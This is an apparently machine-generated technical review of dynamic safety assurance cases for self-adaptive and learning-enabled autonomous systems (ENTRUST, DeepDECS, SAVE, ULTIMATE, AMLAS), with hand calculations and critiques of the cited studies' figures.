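Calinescu and colleagues also ran 30 experiments each for vehicles with 3, 4, 5 and 6 sensors, drawing the cost weights at random from 1 to 500 and the energy figures from 0.1 to 10 joules. Whenever a configuration met R1 to R3, the controller used it, and otherwise the vehicle stopped until a sensor recovered. These 120 experiments are good evidence that the controller makes the right choice according to its models, but much less evidence that the models would match a real sensor in the sea.

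### When the search takes too long

After a change, checking the configurations took under 1.5 seconds of processor time for the three-sensor vehicle (less than 10 milliseconds per configuration) and under 2 seconds for the trading system (less than 30 milliseconds per configuration). The measurements come from ten runs of each system, with seven changes per run, on a laptop with a 2.5 GHz processor.

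Both systems have a 2-second limit, which leaves the trading system almost no time to spare. Each extra sensor roughly doubles the number of configurations, and a third supplier for each of the six trading services would raise the total from 2⁶ to 3⁶. The times below are hand calculations, not measurements, based on the upper figures of 10 and 30 milliseconds. They assume that the vehicle still has 21 speeds to choose from.

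| System | Configurations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 3 sensors | 147 | 1.5 seconds |
| Vehicle, 4 sensors | 315 | 3.2 seconds |
| Vehicle, 6 sensors | 1,323 | 13 seconds |
| Trading, 2 suppliers per service | 64 | 1.9 seconds |
| Trading, 3 suppliers per service | 729 | 22 seconds |
| Trading, 5 suppliers per service | 15,625 | 7.8 minutes |

The larger vehicles would probably take even longer than this, because each check also becomes harder. A sensor that is on has six possible states in the model, so three sensors have up to 216 joint states and six have up to 46,656. Calinescu and colleagues report that processor time grows exponentially, and they consider the current version suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations. That seems optimistic for a 2-second limit, since at the upper figures 2 seconds is enough for about 200 vehicle configurations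 or 66 trading configurations.

A slow search does not make the vehicle break R4, since the vehicle stops when time runs out, but it could make the vehicle useless. In the version that responds to sensor signals, a new search starts only when another rate arrives, and that search would take just as long. A six-sensor vehicle might therefore stop at the first fault and stay there, collecting no data even though the argument for its failsafe configuration is valid. An assessor should ask how often the system is likely to enter that configuration, and whether the 2-second limit was active in the random experiments with six sensors.

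Calinescu and colleagues consider the delays acceptable where changes are much rarer than checks and the system can wait in its failsafe configuration. They also point to faster methods. In earlier work on a variant of the vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance cut the average time to choose a configuration by more than a factor of ten in many scenarios. They left it to future work to combine such methods with ENTRUST. PRISM can also simulate the models instead of checking them exhaustively, which is quicker but gives approximate results, so the argument would need to state the margin of error.

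An easier method may work for this vehicle. R1 and R2 concern expected totals, and the sensors in the model work independently, so the total for a combination is the sum of its sensors' individual totals. The controller could check each sensor separately at each speed and add the results. Six sensors would need about 126 small checks instead of 1,323 large ones. Simple addition would not work for the trading services, because they are steps in one workflow, but formulas derived before deployment might work.

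### What the tests leave open

The vehicle and all the changes in these experiments were simulated. The trading system was a prototype that ran on a single computer, without the network delays that a broker's system would face. Calinescu and colleagues reduced the risk of unrealistic examples by building the vehicle on established software for marine robots and by working with a foreign exchange expert. They also published their data so that others could repeat the work. Two systems are still a small sample, and both fit the method well because they have a few adjustable settings and an obvious safe state, whereas an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the vehicle's zero speed.

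The assessment of the assurance cases is weaker than that of the controllers. Calinescu and colleagues checked their own arguments against guidelines from safety standards and found them well structured and properly supported. They acknowledge that they had not tested ENTRUST in the real world, which they would need to do before approaching a regulator. They still describe the experiments as "strong empirical evidence" that the systems make the right decisions and generate valid assurance cases. That description is fair for the decisions, at least in simulation, but too strong for the validity of the cases, because no independent assessor tried to find fault with them.

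Evidence from outside the original team is hard to find. Calinescu and colleagues wrote that industrial partners had given feedback and were using the method to plan future projects, but they reported no results from those projects. Later researchers have worked on the same problem in other ways. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) covers platoons of road vehicles and fleets of cooperating robots, which can combine their services in too many ways for engineers to assure every combination in advance. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* develops argument patterns for collaborative robots and proposes using a digital twin, a running simulation of the robot, to reduce uncertainty. Neither paper replicates the ENTRUST experiments. A useful replication would give an outside team the published models and a real vehicle, and let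 an assessor who had no part in the design examine the stored arguments afterwards.

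## Applying the method to systems with machine-learned components

The evidence for ENTRUST does not show that it works for learning-enabled systems, though some later work presents it as a method for them. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, for example, lists it under "self-adaptive and learning-enabled systems". A learning-enabled system has at least one component, often its perception, that developers produced by machine learning, and neither the underwater vehicle nor the currency-trading system has one. ENTRUST also assumes that the controlled system already works correctly, which is a poor assumption for a neural network.

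Learned components complicate stage 6, when the MAPE loop puts observed values into the Markov models. The vehicle's controller can count how many measurements a sensor takes per second, but not how often a camera's network mistakes a rock for open water, because it would need to know the right answer each time. The error rates usually have to come from labelled tests before deployment, and they change with the inputs, so a network that does well in daylight may do badly in fog. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of the perception errors for each environmental condition, using sensor readings collected in advance, so it covers only the conditions that engineers thought to include.

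### From test results to a controller

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) describe DeepDECS, a method that measures a neural network's errors and then builds a controller that allows for them. In their main example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints, and another machine may cross its path. At each waypoint, a neural network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision, and the journey should also be short.

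The first stage tests the network on labelled examples and checks how far to trust each prediction. One check is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and another is whether a tiny change in the input could alter the prediction. With the confidence check alone, the 49,000 test examples divide as follows.

| True situation | Prediction | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
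| Collision course | Collision course | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| Collision course | Clear | 180 | 353 |
| Clear | Clear | 25,095 | 8,571 |
| Clear | Collision course | 1,266 | 8,447 |

When the path is clear, the network is right 95% of the time if it is confident and 50% of the time if it isn't.

For the second stage, engineers write a Markov chain of the robot as if it had perfect perception, and a software tool adds the errors. The chain needs the probability of each combination of prediction and check result. For a robot that is actually on a collision course, the table gives 41% for a confident correct prediction, 50% for an unconfident correct one, 3% for a confident mistake and 6% for an unconfident mistake. These must add up to 100%. Under the formula for these combined probabilities, the article's worked example instead prints the separate accuracies of confident and unconfident predictions,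 93% and 89%. An engineer who copied those figures into the chain would get a wrong model, but an assessor can catch the mistake because they add up to more than 100%.

The third stage searches for controllers. With one check, a controller has four settings: the probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. Trying each setting in steps of 0.1 gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers. PRISM calculates the collision risk and expected time for each. The search discards controllers that break the 0.9 limit and keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and time.

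A hand calculation from the published counts shows how much the confidence check helps. In the model, another machine is nearby 80% of the time, and the robot is on a collision course with it in a quarter of those cases. A robot that never waited would therefore avoid a collision only 80% of the time.

| Controller | No collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Waits whenever the network predicts a collision | 97.2% | 12.3 |
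| Also waits when the network is not confident that the path is clear | 98.8% | 14.0 |

The second controller cuts the collision risk by more than half and takes about 14% longer.

These figures are for one move between waypoints, because the Markov chain covers a single waypoint, but the requirement is about the whole journey. If a journey has ten moves with independent risks, a controller that just reaches 0.9 on each would complete 35% of its journeys without a collision. The more cautious controller in the table would complete only 89%. An assessor should ask how many moves a journey has before accepting the 0.9.

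Calinescu and colleagues also built controllers assuming that the network is always right, and the predicted results differed from the actual ones. In their second case study, a system that alerts inattentive drivers, none of those predictions met both limits. Using the two checks together gave the best controllers in both studies, although adding the second helped much less than adding the first. The team evaluated both systems in simulation, with driver data from a driving-simulator study.

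DeepDECS runs its search once, before deployment, and the controller does not adapt if the network gets worse. An engineer would still have to connect the probabilities from DeepDECS to the claims in an assurance case.

### When the test data stop matching the world

DeepDECS's guarantees depend on test data that represent what the network will meet in operation. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees hold only for the assumed operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then encounters snow. They suggest that future versions of DeepDECS monitor for such changes and repeat the process with new data.

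The article describes 20,000 simulated examples for the robot, half of them collisions, with a fifth held back for testing. That would give 4,000 test examples, but the table above has 49,000, and only 11% of those are collision courses. An assessor would need to know where the larger set came from before relying on the error rates measured on it.

In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), Fan and Lin, who are not part of Calinescu's team, try to relax the assumption with a self-adaptive version. Their system regularly checks the network's latest 1,000 predictions. If accuracy has fallen below 90%, the system retrains the network on recent mistakes, measures its new error rates and searches for a new controller. A second copy of the software does this work while the first keeps the robot running. The system keeps the old network if the new one scores below 80%.

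They trained the first network on a narrow set of examples and then exposed it to a much wider range.

| Method | Accuracy | Safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| No retraining | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |

Random guessing was safer than the outdated network, probably because guessing made the robot wait more often. Retraining raised safety to just above the required 90%, but only on average, so the robot may have spent long periods below that level.

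The bigger difficulty is that the system has to identify which predictions were wrong. A simulator can supply the true outcome every time, but a real robot that waits has no record of whether it would have collided, so it can't distinguish a correct warning from a false alarm.

There also seems to be an error in the model itself, which accurate error rates would not fix. In Fan and Lin's worked example, a shift in the inputs lowers safety from 93.51% to 78.78%. A hand calculation reproduces both figures exactly if the model keeps an old collision course on record after the robot has waited, so that moving off still counts as a collision even when the robot looks again and finds nobody there. Correcting this gives 98.7% before the shift and 79.1% after it, a drop of about 20 percentage points rather than 15. The Markov chain printed in the DeepDECS article also has no step that clears the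 old record.

Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) present another approach, SAVE, in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. The team is mostly from York and includes Simos Gerasimou, who co-wrote the ENTRUST paper, but not Calinescu. SAVE leaves the learned parts unchanged and keeps the system out of situations that have become dangerous. For an autonomous ship, a situation combines the number of nearby vessels of each type with the time to a possible collision. A Markov chain contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or into a failure, and SAVE updates them during operation. If a failure becomes too likely, SAVE blocks the worst situation, recalculates and repeats. The ship makes an emergency stop when it reaches a blocked situation.

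SAVE found an acceptable controller for 14 of 20 simulated variants where a fixed controller broke a requirement. It could block at most four situations. All six failures broke the requirement about near-collisions, the more serious of the two.

That requirement is also very loose. The probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations must stay below 0.95, so a ship with a 94% chance of one would pass. SAVE's severity score is the amount by which the probability exceeds the limit, so it can't go above 0.05. Two of the six failures scored 0.04999, which means a near-collision was almost certain. Vázquez and colleagues point out that every failure scored above 0.04, but three of the successes they list did too, so an operator can't use the score to predict whether SAVE will succeed.

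The six failures suggest that SAVE needs a verified failsafe like the one in ENTRUST. The tests also changed the transition probabilities at random instead of using the errors of a real perception network. A ship that misidentifies the vessels around it might not detect that it has entered a blocked situation.

### Several models at once

In a larger system, a learned component can affect several calculations that depend on each other. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, introduce a framework called ULTIMATE for analysing such models together. One example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. It needs four models:

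- A continuous-time Markov chain gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds.
- A discrete-time Markov chain describes how well two learned classifiers, one fast and one more accurate, recognise whether the person is all right.
- Another discrete-time chain describes how the robot chooses between the classifiers.
- A partially observable Markov decision process, which is a model for choosing actions without seeing the full state, covers the dressing itself.

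The dressing model needs results from the first two. The two models that involve the classifiers also depend on each other, since the choice of classifier both affects accuracy and depends on it. ULTIMATE works out the order of the calculations, turns this circular dependency into equations and solves them. It then finds the dressing policy with the lowest probability of failure.

This could improve a dynamic assurance case by letting engineers see how a drop in a classifier's accuracy affects the claim about dressing, not just a claim about the classifier. But the error rates still come from outside the models, so a wrong rate for one classifier would affect every result that depends on it.

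The dressing calculation took 3.1 seconds on a laptop, and the sample properties in the other four case studies took 3 seconds or less. That is fast enough for design work but too slow for the 2-second limit in the ENTRUST test systems. The team presented ULTIMATE at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists it as an active project in a £59 million British programme that aims to use AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

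### An argument for the learned component

None of these methods explains why a certifier should trust the network's training data or its tests. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS for building that part of the case. Calinescu and Habli are among the authors. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define what the component does in the system and which hazards it could contribute to.
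2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Justify the data for training and testing.
4. Justify the way developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Show that the component still meets the safety requirements once it is part of the system.

Each stage comes with a GSN argument pattern. The main example is a network that recognises road signs for a self-driving car. It could miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, or recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that the car brakes on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these mistakes. An AMLAS argument could be a separate module in an ENTRUST case, to support the error rates in the Markov models.

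In the article, Paterson, Calinescu and colleagues argue that established methods for assuring software components do not apply to machine-learned ones, because developers replace detailed specifications with data. They still use a safety case, but with different evidence.

AMLAS focuses on offline supervised learning, and mainly on components such as image classifiers rather than large language models. Fan and Lin's robot retrains its network during operation, so each new network would need fresh evidence for stages 3 to 6. Remeasuring accuracy would provide only part of that evidence.

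### Lowering confidence when operation contradicts a claim

A certifier also needs to know what happens when experience starts to contradict the argument. ENTRUST has no rule for losing confidence in a claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose one. Each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, they are:

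belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

During operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the cones within range. The new rule adds these frames to the test counts and also moves some belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the violations. Adding the frames alone would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551 after two bad frames out of ten. Under the new rule, confidence falls at once and recovers slowly, which is sensible for a safety claim.

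The monitor in the example is too lenient, though. A frame in which the network misses four cones out of ten counts as evidence for the detector, even though it found 96% of them in tests. A frame with no cones also counts in its favour, so confidence could rise while the car drives along an empty road. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need a lot of tuning. Their monitor also gets the true positions of the cones from the simulator, so a real car would need a substitute, such as comparing the camera with another sensor.

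### Keeping up with further changes

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* sets out a fuller plan for responding to a fall in confidence. If confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. Engineers then work out which other claims this affects and how much effort new evidence would take. Tools can repeat the easier checks automatically, while people review the highest-stakes claims.

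So far, only the pre-deployment part of the method has been implemented. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a software plugin reruns the PRISM model checker and redraws the assurance argument. Engineers still have to insert the markers for later updates by hand. The example system is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Run-time monitoring and learned components are left for future work. ENTRUST covers a narrower range of changes, but its controllers did update the assurance arguments during operation, at least in simulation.

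The same work compares the plan with principles that the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published jointly. According to its summary, the regulators want safety documentation to evolve and developers to watch for drift. This does not mean they would accept a safety case that software renews without human review, so a developer would have to settle that with the regulator before deployment.

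The changes are harder to follow in systems built on large language models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and described several reasons. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks have no stable right answer to test against. An outside supplier may also update the model without telling the company that uses it.

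Lee and colleagues conclude that safety cases for AI must be dynamic, with new claims and evidence as the system changes. Their reasons also cast doubt on how well ENTRUST's dynamic cases would scale, since ENTRUST handles only changes that engineers planned for. It might miss an unannounced update, and its safety argument would not cover a newly discovered ability. Even if engineers knew that a supplier had replaced the collision-prediction network, all eight counts in the robot's table would be out of date, and someone would have to run thousands of labelled tests before PRISM could calculate the risk again.
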